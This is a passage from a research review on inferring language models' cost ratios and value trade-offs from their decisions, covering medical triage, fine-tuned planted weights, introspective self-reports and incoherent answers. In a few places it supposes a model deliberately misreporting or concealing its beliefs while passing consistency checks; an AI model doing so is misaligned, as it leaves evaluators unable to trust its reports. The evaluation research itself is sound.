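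Yamin and colleagues tested this further by predicting how much each addition to the prompt would reduce the harm from wrong decisions. If adding a true probability only corrected a model's beliefs, putting that probability into the old cost function should predict the effect. The correlation between predicted and actual reductions was −0.26. It rose to 0.75 when the researchers also used costs fitted to the new decisions. Those later predictions had an advantage because they used the decisions they were meant to predict, but the negative correlation is enough to show that the added probability did more than update a belief.

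### Telling a model which costs to use

If a model can adopt a loss ratio on request, the ratio it uses by default matters less. In the diagnosis study, Yamin and colleagues listed the losses for a missed case, a false alarm and a deferral in the prompt, then fitted the model's losses again to see whether they had moved to the requested values. They measured movement on a logarithmic scale and counted 80% to 120% of the required distance as on target. If a model started with a ratio of 2 and was asked for 8, a fitted ratio from about 6.1 to 10.6 would count.

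The ratios usually moved in the right direction, but not reliably by the right amount. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to get the amount right, while GPT-5 with minimal reasoning tended to adjust too little and Llama too much. Ratios moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 25% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and an even larger share for DeepSeek. This happened more often with the ratio of missed cases to false alarms than with the cost of deferring.

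The predicted benefit of each requested cost function correlated at 0.56 with the benefit the researchers observed. When they replaced the requested costs with costs fitted to the new decisions, the correlation rose to 0.91. So the models behaved much as if they had adopted a new cost function, though often not the one in the prompt.

### Emergency triage

A later experiment used newer models and removed the option of deferring. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer yes or no to whether a patient should go to the emergency department immediately. They used 1,248 case variants from an earlier test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service. Clinicians wrote the original cases, and each appeared in 16 versions that differed in details such as the patient's race and sex, so the variants covered about 78 distinct clinical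 situations.

The researchers tested a larger and a smaller model from each of three families: GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini, Claude Fable 5 and Sonnet 5, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Flash. They tested each model at three levels of reasoning. As before, they asked for probabilities and decisions in separate contexts. They then found the cost ratio that best explained each model's decisions.

With no costs in the prompt, the inferred ratios moderately to strongly favoured avoiding missed emergencies. They differed between models and between reasoning levels of the same model. A hospital that upgrades its model, or lowers the reasoning level to save money, may therefore change its triage policy without meaning to.

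For the steering test, the prompt included a penalty for each type of error and an instruction to choose the decision with the lowest expected penalty. Seven versions of the prompt ranged from heavily penalising unnecessary referrals to heavily penalising missed emergencies.

| Models | Response to the requested ratio |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, all reasoning levels | Followed it closely over most of the range |
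| GPT-5-mini and both DeepSeek models, with reasoning | Followed it closely over most of the range |
| GPT-5-mini and both DeepSeek models, with little or no reasoning | Hardly moved |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 | Moved the right way but not far enough, especially at extremes such as 0.1 and 100 |

Extreme ratios are also hard to measure. A ratio of 50 puts the threshold at 2%, and a ratio of 100 puts it at 1%. If a model never reports a probability between 1% and 2%, its decisions will be the same under both ratios. This may account for some of the shortfall at the top of the range, but the other families had the same cases.

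For most models and prompts, 80% to 100% of decisions agreed with the model's own probability and its inferred ratio, but the ratio was again fitted to those same decisions. The steering result is better evidence that the ratios mean something, because the researchers chose which ratio to request and the inferred ratio usually followed it.

### Missed emergencies and the deployed service

ChatGPT Health had missed more than half of the clear emergencies in the earlier test. Yamin and colleagues asked whether it had failed to recognise them or had set too high a threshold for referral. Their main comparison used 576 variants, of which 64 were emergencies. The service had caught 48% of these emergencies, with a false-alarm rate of about 10%. GPT-5-mini, which reportedly ran the service, was good at ranking patients by risk, as were the other models compared. With high reasoning, these models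 gave a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency 95% to 99% of the time.

When the prompt weighted a missed emergency five or ten times as heavily as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies that GPT-5-mini caught rose by about half, and unnecessary referrals did not increase. The researchers conclude that much of the model's failure to catch emergencies came from an unstated preference against referring people.

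This conclusion is provisional for several reasons. The version of the service in the original test is no longer available, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed its system prompt, safeguards or exact settings, so the researchers couldn't reproduce it. The service's published decisions agreed most with those of GPT-5-mini at medium or high reasoning. But even at the same false-alarm rate, it caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed, and no single cost ratio can explain that. Lowering a threshold also usually adds some false alarms. GPT-5-mini improved without adding any, which suggests that the instruction made its decisions follow its probabilities more closely, as well as changing its priorities. The 64 emergencies also cover only about four clinical situations, because each case has 16 versions.

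An inferred ratio can also mislead readers about what happens to patients. Most of the models were poorly calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities didn't match how often patients needed emergency care. Suppose a model refers every patient it gives at least a 10% chance of needing emergency care, but 30% of the patients at that threshold do. Its inferred ratio is 9, which sounds cautious, but a well-calibrated doctor who referred the same patients would have a ratio of only 2.3.

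Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital could avoid this problem by having clinicians review a sample of local cases and choose a target ratio. An analyst would then find the threshold on the model's probabilities that minimizes total loss on those cases. The hospital could apply this threshold outside the model, so the result wouldn't depend on the model following an instruction.

### When stated costs make little difference

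Other experiments have found much weaker responses to stated penalties. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), models could answer or skip exam questions. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points, and skipping earned nothing, so a model should answer only if its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ). That threshold is 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for 100. The models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100.

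One of them, GPT-5-mini, reported an average confidence of 67% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, when the penalty was 10 or more, and only 26% of its decisions to answer or skip matched that confidence. Using the formula to make these decisions from its reported confidence, instead of leaving them to the model, cut its average loss, on a scale adjusted for the penalty, from 0.54 to 0.09. Its reported confidence therefore contained useful information about its chances that its own decisions didn't reflect. This may differ from the triage result because sending a patient home and referring her are both ordinary answers to a triage question, whereas skipping an exam question goes against a strong tendency to answer.

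A prompt's wording can affect a model's decisions more than the stated threshold does. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, studied 12 versions of four small open models on factual questions. At a stated threshold of 75%, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average rate of abstaining from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The rate had little room to rise, but it also barely changed in four other models that abstained between 38% and 66% of the time. An evaluator who tried only one threshold could have mistaken the effect of the extra line for careful weighing of risks.

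In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) compared three ways of stating the same trade-off. In one of their tasks, where the model decided whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, the prompt either said to screen if the probability of disease was at least 33.3%, said that a missed case was twice as costly as a false alarm, or offered a bet that gained 2 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 if not. All three imply a threshold of one in three. Of the three models whose thresholds they plotted, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the stated thresholds and varied little between wordings. Qwen3 32B and especially Gemma 3 4B departed further from them, and weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet. For such models, an inferred cost ratio depends partly on the prompt's wording.

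### Whether models act on the probabilities they report

All the inferred ratios depend on the assumption that the model acts on the probability it reports. If a model switches at a probability of 16.7%, its true ratio is 5. But if it reports half the probability it acts on, the evaluator will see it switch at 8.3% and infer a ratio of 11.

In the diagnosis study, Yamin and colleagues checked how sensitive their results were to errors in the reported probabilities. Adding random noise that moved the probabilities by about 10% on average changed the typical cost ratio by at most 2.5%. Averaging five reports for each patient changed it by less than 2%. Both checks address random error, which partly cancels out over many patients. They would not detect a systematic error, such as a model halving every probability it reports.

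The researchers also asked for probabilities with the costs already in the prompt. If belief and value were fully separate, the costs would not affect the probabilities. GPT-5's reported probabilities shifted only slightly more than they did when the same question was repeated, but Llama's shifted about twice as much, and DeepSeek's nearly as much as Llama's. The fitted ratios of missed-case to false-alarm cost stayed similar except for Llama's, which changed by 0.59 in the median setting.

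*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by largely the same group, tested the assumption on the same tasks and models. If a model's stated probability reflects all its information about a patient, then among patients given a 30% chance of heart disease, those the model diagnoses should be no more likely to have the disease than those it clears. If they are more likely to have it, the model's decisions contain information that its stated probabilities leave out.

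In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decisions contained information about the true diagnosis that the reported probabilities did not, though often only a little. Adding the decision to the reported probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by about 5% to 6% on average for DeepSeek and the two GPT-5 configurations, and by 15% for Llama. The reduction was largest on the heart disease task, at 16% across models.

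A model can fail this test without concealing any of its belief if it treats a missed case as worse for some patients than for others. For example, if it gave more weight to missing heart disease in older patients, who are also more likely to have it, its decisions would carry extra information about the disease even with an honest report. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that decisions alone can't distinguish this from concealment, and they count any such information as belief.

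They also tested whether the models' choices shifted towards diagnosis as the reported probability rose. The choices clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations, and only Llama on the fever task clearly violated the condition. Passing both tests would show that a model behaves like someone who believes the reported numbers, but a model that deliberately misreported its beliefs could also pass.

Smolin and Wilder give the assumption more support. They collected 16 kinds of answer about each case, including a probability, a rating of how likely the event was, and 13 decisions. They then estimated the single hidden belief that best accounted for these answers. In the best models, the reported probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive power of the belief estimated from all the other answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models choosing whether to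 take on paid contracts also made roughly rational decisions, given the chances of success they reported.

Reported probabilities can predict a model's decisions well even if they are on a different scale from the probabilities it acts on. Smolin and Wilder defined the hidden belief to match the reported probability on average, so a model that always reported half the probability it acted on could still be highly predictable. Their prompts with an explicit threshold are more informative about scale. If a model told to screen at 20% begins screening patients when its separately reported probability reaches 20%, it probably uses the same scale for reporting and deciding. GPT-5.6 Terra's reported probabilities came close to matching the stated thresholds in this way, and so did those of the more capable models in the triage study when Yamin and colleagues gave them thresholds instead of costs.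 These results don't show whether a model uses the same probability when the prompt mentions neither thresholds nor costs.

Asking for the probability in a separate context is also a problem because a model can form different beliefs about the same case in different runs. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write several lines of reasoning about each case, then asked for the probability several times after each one. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences between the lines of reasoning. A probability from one run is therefore only an estimate of the belief behind a decision in another. Asking in the same run would avoid this, but the stated probability could then influence the decision, as it did in the diagnosis study.

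A model's confidence appears to drive its decisions, but the number it reports appears to capture only part of that confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B along a direction associated with confidence. The share of questions it declined to answer fell from 66.5% at the lowest setting to 7% at the highest. In all four models they analysed, stated confidence and the confidence implied by answer probabilities each helped to predict whether the model would decline, even after accounting for the other. An evaluator with access to the answer probabilities can therefore infer the cost ratio separately from each measure. If the two ratios differ widely, the decisions don't support a single estimate of how the model weighs one error against the other.

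## Tests against weights planted by training

In the diagnosis study, the weights that models said they gave each kind of error differed from the weights fitted to their decisions. The study couldn't check which were right, because nobody knew which weights the models used. Every comparison so far between two methods of measuring a model's weights has the same problem. To test a method's accuracy, researchers have to put known weights into a model and check whether the method recovers them. They put the weights in by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples.

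### One hundred imagined choosers

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) planted weights in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They invented 100 choosers, each with one kind of decision to make, such as Macbeth, who chose between condos, and Thor, who chose between refrigerators. Each chooser's two options always differed on the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for condos. The researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100 for each chooser and scored the options with an additive value function that was linear in each attribute. A negative weight means the chooser wants less of that attribute.

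The researchers fine-tuned both models on 50 choices by each chooser, or 5,000 in all. The examples showed the options and the choice but never the weights. The researchers then measured the weights in two ways.

1. The model made 50 new choices for each chooser, each in a fresh context. A logit model fitted to these choices gave the inferred weights.
2. In ten other contexts per chooser, the model saw two options and reported how heavily it weighted each attribute, from −100 to 100, without saying which option it chose. The averages of these reports were the stated weights.

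| Weights compared | Correlation, GPT-4o | Correlation, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted and inferred | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Inferred and stated | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Inferred, and those stated by the model before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Inferred and stated, after training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Common sense can't explain the match between stated and inferred weights, because the planted weights were random. Macbeth, for example, was as likely to be given a preference for low ceilings as for high ones. The match is also unlikely to come from ordinary, predictable preferences that survived fine-tuning, because the original models' reports should then have matched the inferred weights too, and they were almost unrelated. Nor could the fine-tuned models have worked out their weights from their earlier choices, because no context contained both a choice and a report.

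To train each model in self-report, the researchers showed it the planted weights of 50 choosers as correct answers to the report question. They tested it on the other 50 choosers, then swapped the halves. They used planted rather than inferred weights as the answers because the inferred weights might still contain traces of common-sense preferences, which a model could learn to guess.

### From correlations to exchange rates

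Fine-tuning may not have planted GPT-4o's weights perfectly, and 50 choices give only a rough estimate of five weights. Both errors would lower the correlation between planted and inferred weights, which was 0.84. If the errors are unrelated, the inferred weights correlate at 0.84 or better with the weights GPT-4o used. By the same reasoning, its stated weights at first had a correlation of between 0.54 and 0.64 with the weights it used, so the weights inferred from its choices were more accurate. After training in self-report, that correlation was between 0.74 and 0.88, so the stated weights may have been about as accurate as the inferred ones.

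Even a correlation of 0.75 leaves large errors in individual weights. When weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100, guessing zero every time gives a typical error of 58 points. Predicting the weights from reports reduces the typical error to 49 points if the reports correlate with the weights at 0.54, and to 38 points if they correlate at 0.75.

Suppose a researcher plants the official's values in a model, with weights of −100 for exposure, −60 for waiting and −20 for cost. One wrongful wait is then worth 12 exposed records. If the model reports −80 for exposure and −75 for waiting, the rate rises to about 19 records, even though the errors of 20 and 15 points are both much smaller than 38 points. Reports this accurate can distinguish attributes that matter a lot from those that matter little, but they are a poor basis for calculating an exchange rate.

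People don't do much better. Plunkett and colleagues cite about 0.80 as the highest correlation found between the weights people report and the weights behind their choices.

Like direct importance rating, the report question is flawed because it mentions no ranges. For instance, it gives the suction power of two vacuum cleaners but not that of the weakest and strongest on offer. Each range stayed the same throughout the experiment, so a language model could do well without considering it. A researcher could test whether the model considers ranges by halving one after the fine-tuning. The correct new weight would be half the planted one, whereas for an ordinary model it would depend on a value function that nobody has observed.

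### Weights that nobody planted

In a third experiment, both models made 100 choices for each of 100 new choosers, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal. The weights inferred from these choices were the models' native ones, because the new choosers had not appeared in the fine-tuning. Before training in self-report, the models' stated weights correlated with the inferred weights at 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.40 for GPT-4o mini. After training on reports about the original 100 choosers, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.70.

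The design no longer rules out common sense as an explanation here. A model that assumes Valjean wants cheap cereal can use that assumption both to choose for him and to answer a question about his priorities. The correlations of 0.46 and 0.40 are therefore weak evidence that the models can report on their own choices.

The improvement is more informative, because the training examples contained only random weights, so the models couldn't have learned from them what people usually want. But the models could have learned how to use the scale. The question asks how "heavily" the model weighted each attribute and doesn't explain what a negative number means. A model that strongly prefers quiet vacuum cleaners might have an inferred weight of −80 on noise but report 80, because noise mattered a great deal. Training on examples with negative weights would correct this misunderstanding without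 improving the model's access to its own weights. Comparing only the sizes of the reported and inferred weights would show how much of the improvement comes from this correction.

### Whether the reports come from inside knowledge

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel call the work on planted weights the most carefully controlled positive result on models' reports about themselves in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026). They agree that it rules out guessing from the prompt, but fine-tuning might have stored a description, such as "Macbeth likes low ceilings", alongside the tendency to choose low ceilings. The model could then retrieve the description without access to the process that makes its choices. Plunkett and colleagues raise the same possibility.

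The difference matters to evaluators because if later training changed a model's choices but not its stored description, the model's reports would become wrong with no outward sign of the change.

Some evidence suggests that a model's self-descriptions can track changes in its behaviour. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to predict how its answers would change if part of the prompt were different. The correct answers in the training data came from the model's original behaviour, but its behaviour shifted slightly during training. Where the old and new behaviour called for different predictions, the model's predictions matched the new behaviour in 63% to 82% of cases, depending on the task. The predictions followed the new behaviour only when training also kept the model's behaviour close to the original.

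Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the planted-weights experiment on open models, which let them examine the networks themselves. They trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, on choices alone. All five learned to choose by the planted weights, which had a correlation of about 0.9 with the weights inferred from their choices. Only the largest model showed signs of learning to report the planted weights. The reports of the 4-billion and 8-billion models correlated negatively with their choices, which the researchers can't fully explain.

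With better training settings, the largest model learned to choose long before it could report.

| Qwen3-32B | Planted and inferred weights | Inferred and stated weights |
|---|---|---|
| After 1,000 training steps | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| After 3,000 training steps | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The training contained no examples of reports. A model can therefore choose according to stable weights and still describe them badly, so a poor report isn't evidence that it lacks them. The gap between choices and reports may also depend on whether the model reasons before answering, since early reports were much less affected in a single run with reasoning switched on. Google's Gemma 4 didn't show the same delay, but it also combined good choices with poor reports in some training runs. Only runs with its 31-billion-parameter version produced both good choices and good reports.

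Atkinson and colleagues switched off the effects of fine-tuning in one group of layers after another to find out what had changed in Qwen3-32B, which processes text through a stack of 64 layers. The version with accurate reports relied on information about the weights that was five or six layers earlier in the stack. The researchers suspect that the parts of the network that put information into words can use the weights only if they are available early enough.

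An experiment on the 14-billion-parameter model, whose reports are normally inaccurate, supports this. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers made its reports much more accurate than training all of them. Training only the later layers left the correlation at zero or below.

They then tested whether accurate reports share a cause with the choices they describe. They built 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair chose well for the same character, but only one reported accurately. For every model, they estimated how much each component of the fine-tuning contributed to choices and to reports, then compared the two patterns on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. They also kept only the components that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the effect on the other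 task remained. The accurate reporters needed an eighth to a twelfth as many components to retain the same share.

This is evidence against a wholly separate stored description, at least for the accurate reporters as a group. But all the accurate reporters were built on the 3,000-step version of Qwen3-32B and all the inaccurate ones on the 1,000-step version, so some of the difference could come from the longer training. Within the 1,000-step version alone, shared components correlated only weakly with accuracy across 100 characters (0.20, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.38). The two groups' scores also overlap, so an evaluator couldn't use them to certify a particular model's reports.

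### Attributes that models name and attributes that decide

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, studied models' reports about choices they had not been trained to make. They tested four models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, each with more and with less reasoning. The models chose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option had four attributes rated low, medium or high, and was better than the other on at least one. The model named its choice and the attribute it reported as most important.

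The researchers fitted a logit model to each language model's choices on 400 problems and tested it on 100 others, where it correctly predicted 80.4% of the choices. In 61.0% of answers, the language model named the attribute that contributed most in favour of the predicted choice in the fitted model. This rate ranged from 37% for GPT-5-nano on software problems with little reasoning to 85% for GPT-5-mini on policy problems with more reasoning. Asking for a separate importance score for every attribute gave a similar overall rate of 61.3%.

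The 61% figure understates agreement in one respect, because agreement could not exceed about 80%. When the formula predicts the wrong option, its driver favours that option, so a model that gives a reason for its own choice can't match that driver. The models reached three-quarters of the limit.

A report can also match by chance, however. If the problems used the three levels equally often, about a quarter of them had only one attribute in favour of each option. A model that picked at random among the attributes favouring its choice would then name the one that drove the choice at least about 60% of the time. The reports did better than that, but not by much.

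Many of the mismatches were close calls. In the quarter of cases where the top two attributes' contributions were closest, the models named an attribute other than the one that drove the choice 42% of the time, compared with 11% in the quarter with the clearest driver. The models also didn't name attributes arbitrarily. When the researchers replaced a drug's durability with the symmetry of its packaging, the models named symmetry in fewer than 1% of answers.

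The strongest evidence for the fitted formula comes from hiding information from the model. In 314 cases where the named attribute and the driver differed, Freedman and Toni hid one or the other. Hiding the driver changed the choice in 59% of cases, and hiding the named attribute changed it in 36%. Some of these changes are noise, since answers to different versions of the same problem disagreed about 27% of the time across the study. The difference still suggests that an evaluator should trust the inferred weights over the model's explanation when the two conflict.

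### Planting an attitude to risk

Buchanan and Foster planted a single number, the risk aversion β in their portfolio formula, in Llama 3.1 8B. For each pair of portfolios, they calculated the log-odds that a chooser with the target β would pick one over the other. They then fine-tuned the model until the gap between its scores for the two answer letters matched those log-odds. These targets gave the model more information than the choices of Macbeth and Thor did, because they also specified how strongly to prefer an option.

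| Target β | β estimated on new pairs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 0.000003 |
| 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 0.000017 |

The errors would hardly matter in practice. A chooser with the higher target β should accept a portfolio with a standard deviation of 40% over one with an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20% once the riskier portfolio's expected return reaches 14.0%. With the estimated β, the required return is 14.1%. But the estimates are about 4 and 3.5 standard errors from their targets, so both targets are outside the 95% intervals that these standard errors imply, although the paper says they are inside. The standard errors are therefore too small even when the formula is right and the wording of the question never changes.

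The estimates also recovered how decisively the model had learned to choose. In three versions of the training with the lower β, the researchers set the strength of preference per unit of value at 1, 2 and 4, and the estimates were 1.00, 2.00 and 3.99.

Both trained models scored 0.99 for treating identical portfolios alike, up from 0.84 before training. The training directly penalised position bias, which makes this gain less impressive. It also penalised cycles and changes in the odds between two portfolios when a worse third one was added.

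An earlier version of the training concentrated on matching the score gaps. Pairwise comparisons recovered both values of β just as well from the models trained this way, but those models scored only 0.59 and 0.36 for ignoring the worse third portfolio. An analyst can therefore measure a trade-off accurately from pairs even when the model fails a coherence test that uses three options.

### What carries over to untrained models

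None of these experiments tested swing weights, matching questions or yes-or-no offers. A researcher could test these methods by fine-tuning a model on choices between records systems in which one wrongful wait is worth 12 exposed records. Each method should then return 12. Training other copies of the model on rates of 3 and 40 would show whether the answers depend on the planted rate or only on what seems reasonable.

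A good result for one model would not automatically apply to another. The Qwen3 models chose about equally well at every size, but the accuracy of their reports ranged from good to worse than useless. Accuracy also changed within one model as training continued. To rely on a model's stated weights, an evaluator would need to run the test on that model, which requires permission to fine-tune it.

Planted preferences may also be easier to measure than the values developers care about most. A preference for low ceilings when choosing for Macbeth conflicts with nothing else the model has learned, but a planted disregard for privacy might conflict with its earlier training, and the model might then choose inconsistently across prompts.

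The most important limit of these tests is that the researchers used additive formulas to plant the weights. Recovering those weights shows that a method works on a model that has them, but not that a model without this training has any such weights.

Suppose a model always picks the records system that exposes fewer records, and compares waiting times only when exposure is equal. No number of wrongful waits would justify exposing one more record, so the model has no exchange rate between the two. The fitting procedure in the experiment with Macbeth and Thor would still produce one, because it assumes that very large weights are unlikely. It would give exposure a large but finite weight, which an analyst could divide by the weight on waiting. A researcher could also plant this rule and test whether the consistency checks detect the false rate.

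## What incoherent answers reveal

Suppose an evaluator uses two methods to measure the same model for the records system. Yes-or-no offers give a rate of 12 exposed records per wrongful wait, and a swing questionnaire gives 7.5. No single value function reproduces both results, so the answers are incoherent. The model might have a stable rate that one of the methods measured badly, different rates for different situations, or no rate at all.

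### Seven explanations and how to tell them apart

Random noise is the easiest explanation to test, because averaging over repeated runs reduces it. In the chain check, the official's three answers contradicted each other by 1,000 records. If each answer varied independently with a standard deviation of 300 records, the contradiction in a single run would have a standard deviation of about 520, so 1,000 could be due to chance. Averaged over 100 runs, the contradiction would have a standard deviation of about 52, and an average of 1,000 would need another explanation.

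Repetition doesn't remove a bias towards one position, label or phrase, but a change of format moves it.

The analyst may also have fitted the wrong formula. If the official accepts 12 exposed records per wait when the system is cheap and 30 when it costs £2 million, an additive formula cannot match both rates. Adding a term for the combination of waiting and cost fixes this, but the term should also improve predictions for questions left out of the fit, because enough extra terms will fit any answers.

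A model with a fixed rule against exposing records will turn down every offer, while a model that gives exposure a very heavy weight will accept if the benefit is large enough. To test a harm smaller than exposing one record, an evaluator can offer a small chance of exposing one. If the model refuses a one-in-1,000 chance of exposing a single record even to spare 500 people a wait, then it gives one person's wait less than 1/500,000 of the weight it gives to exposing a record, and a fixed rule is a simpler description of its behavior.

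Some values properly depend on the situation. An official might tolerate more exposure to speed up emergency payments than to speed up routine ones. Models' exchange rates between values also change with the job, and when they do, the answers should still be coherent within each job.

The model may instead form a preference as it answers, based on whatever the question emphasizes. Each method would then give consistent answers, but the methods would disagree with each other in the same direction each time.

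Finally, the model's preferences may be incomplete, so that over a range of amounts it neither prefers one option nor values the two equally. A small improvement to one option then doesn't make the model prefer it.

| Explanation | Nearest rival | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Bias from order or wording | Repeat the same prompt many times. Only noise averages out. |
| Bias from order or wording | Values that depend on context | Swap and paraphrase the options without changing any fact. Only a bias moves the rate. |
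| Wrong formula | Preferences formed in answering | Ask about the same two designs by two methods. If the answers agree, the formula is at fault. |
| Fixed rule | Very heavy weight | Cut the stake to a tiny chance of harm. A rule still gives "no". |
| Values that depend on context | Preferences formed in answering | Use two methods within one job. They agree if the job sets the rate. |
| Preferences formed in answering | Bias from order or wording | Average each method over orders and paraphrases. A bias shrinks, but the gap between methods remains. |
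| Incomplete preferences | Indifference | Improve one option slightly. Indifference ends at once. |

Incoherent answers can have several causes at once. It makes sense to deal with noise and bias first, because either can produce the same patterns as most of the other causes. For example, Qwen3-4B's near-even split between early and late payments looked like an incomplete preference but mostly came from the order of the options.

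### A habit of answering high or low

A steady bias can make a questionnaire look very reliable. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 language models a 300-item personality questionnaire and 24 measures of risk-taking, and compared the results with those of large groups of people.

The questionnaire mixes statements such as "I worry about things" with reversed ones such as "I keep my cool". On a scale from 1 to 5, let F be the average answer to the ordinary statements and R the average answer to the reversed ones. Then

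trait = 3 + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − 3

A model that answers 4 and 2 has a trait score of 4, which indicates fairly high anxiety, and no bias. A model that answers 4 and 4 has a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1 towards high numbers. A questionnaire without reversed statements would give both models the same anxiety score.

People who scored high on the ordinary statements tended to score low on the reversed ones, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 for the five personality traits. Among the models, the correlations were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81. Bias accounted for 9% to 16% of the differences between people and 81% to 90% of the differences between models. Five small or mid-sized models each gave the same number for all 300 statements.

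The bias was stable within each model, so averaging more runs wouldn't remove it. Some models answered high and others low, which is evidence against a general tendency to agree. Proprietary models were less biased, averaging 0.23 on an index where open models averaged 0.48 and the average person scores 0.09.

Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of whether a questionnaire's items belong together, reached 0.85 to 0.96 for the models on instruments with few or no reversed items. Psychologists would normally take such values as evidence of a real trait. On instruments that balanced regular and reversed items, agreement between items fell to about zero. The same thing happened on behavioural tasks such as choosing between lotteries, so replacing ratings with choices doesn't solve the problem by itself.

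These figures describe differences between models, which limits what they can show about any one model. If every model disliked risk to about the same degree, a balanced instrument would show no consistent differences between them, even though the shared dislike was real. That would fit Buchanan and Foster's results, where all 12 models were risk averse but some models' estimates changed a lot with the wording.

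For trade-off weights, the danger is greatest in questionnaires where every scale runs the same way. Suppose a model's swing scores should be 100, 60 and 20, but it adds 20 points to any score it has to choose. It then reports 100, 80 and 40, which raises the value of a wrongful wait from 12 records to 16. The evaluator could reverse the scale in half of the runs, so that 0 means "matters as much as exposure" and 100 means "doesn't matter at all". The correct answer for waiting is then 40, but the model answers 60, which converts to 40 on the original scale. Averaging this with the original 80 gives the correct score of 60. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the scale for half of the items, but nobody has tested whether this works. Pairwise probing already has some protection, because researchers ask each question in both orders.

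### Models that may answer "equal" or "depends"

When a model must choose between two options, its answer can't show that it values them equally, and adding a neutral answer can change the results completely. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 24 models, using 16 values that included truthfulness, privacy, justice and creativity.

The researchers measured each model's ranking of the values in two ways. For the stated ranking, they asked the model which of two values should generally take priority when the two conflict. They asked about every pair in both orders and with five wordings. For the revealed ranking, the model chose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas, such as one in which an AI system monitors a clinical trial. A language model had labelled the values behind each action. Each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen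 action and a loss for the values behind the other. The researchers turned these results into a ranking with the Elo system used in chess.

Each task had a forced version, in which the model had to pick a side, and an expanded version, in which it could also give a neutral answer, either that the two were equal or that it depended. On the expanded stated questions, between 48.2% and 100% of a model's answers were neutral. On the expanded dilemmas, Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 still mostly picked an action, while versions of Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model gave neutral answers to nearly all of them.

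The researchers left neutral answers out of both rankings and then calculated the rank correlation between them.

| Neutral answers allowed | Correlation between stated and revealed rankings |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | Varied widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| In stated questions only | Markedly higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| In stated questions and dilemmas | Near zero or negative for many models |

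So the same model can look consistent or inconsistent depending on where the researcher allows a neutral answer. A natural explanation for the rise to 0.7 is that when a model can answer neutrally on pairs where it has no firm preference, the remaining answers reflect its stronger priorities, which also show up in its choices. But the higher correlation describes only the comparisons in which the model stated a preference.

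The correlation in the third row may fall to near zero largely because there is too little data. Mahajan and colleagues excluded models that were neutral more than 99% of the time, but a model that was neutral 95% of the time would leave only 150 dilemmas for ranking 16 values. They call the remaining choices a weak signal. The low correlation is therefore not evidence that these models act against their stated values.

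"It depends" is also the right answer to some of these questions. The stated questions name two values but no amounts, and even a respondent with definite trade-offs can't say whether privacy should outweigh speed without knowing how many records are involved and how long the delay would be. Adding amounts would test whether missing information explains a model's neutral answers. If those answers became rare once the question specified 1,000 records and 100 people, missing information would be the cause. If they stayed common at every amount, the model would be avoiding the comparison or would have no preference to report.

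More capable models' stated rankings matched their revealed rankings more closely when only the stated questions allowed neutral answers. The rank correlation between this similarity and a capability index was 0.58 across the 16 models that had a score on the index (p = 0.02). This is weak evidence for a trend, because the linear correlation was smaller and not significant, and there was no relationship by either measure in the other two set-ups.

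In a final experiment, the researchers put each model's stated ranking in its prompt, with an instruction to follow it strictly. A few small models became slightly more consistent, but many models became less so, including all the Claude models tested. The researchers suggest that a list of 16 values is too weak to override a model's existing habits. Alternatively, the instruction may have misdescribed the model's values. It required the model to always favour the higher-ranked value, however little of it was at stake, but a model that weighs amounts would have to depart from that order.

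### Ties that survive a small improvement

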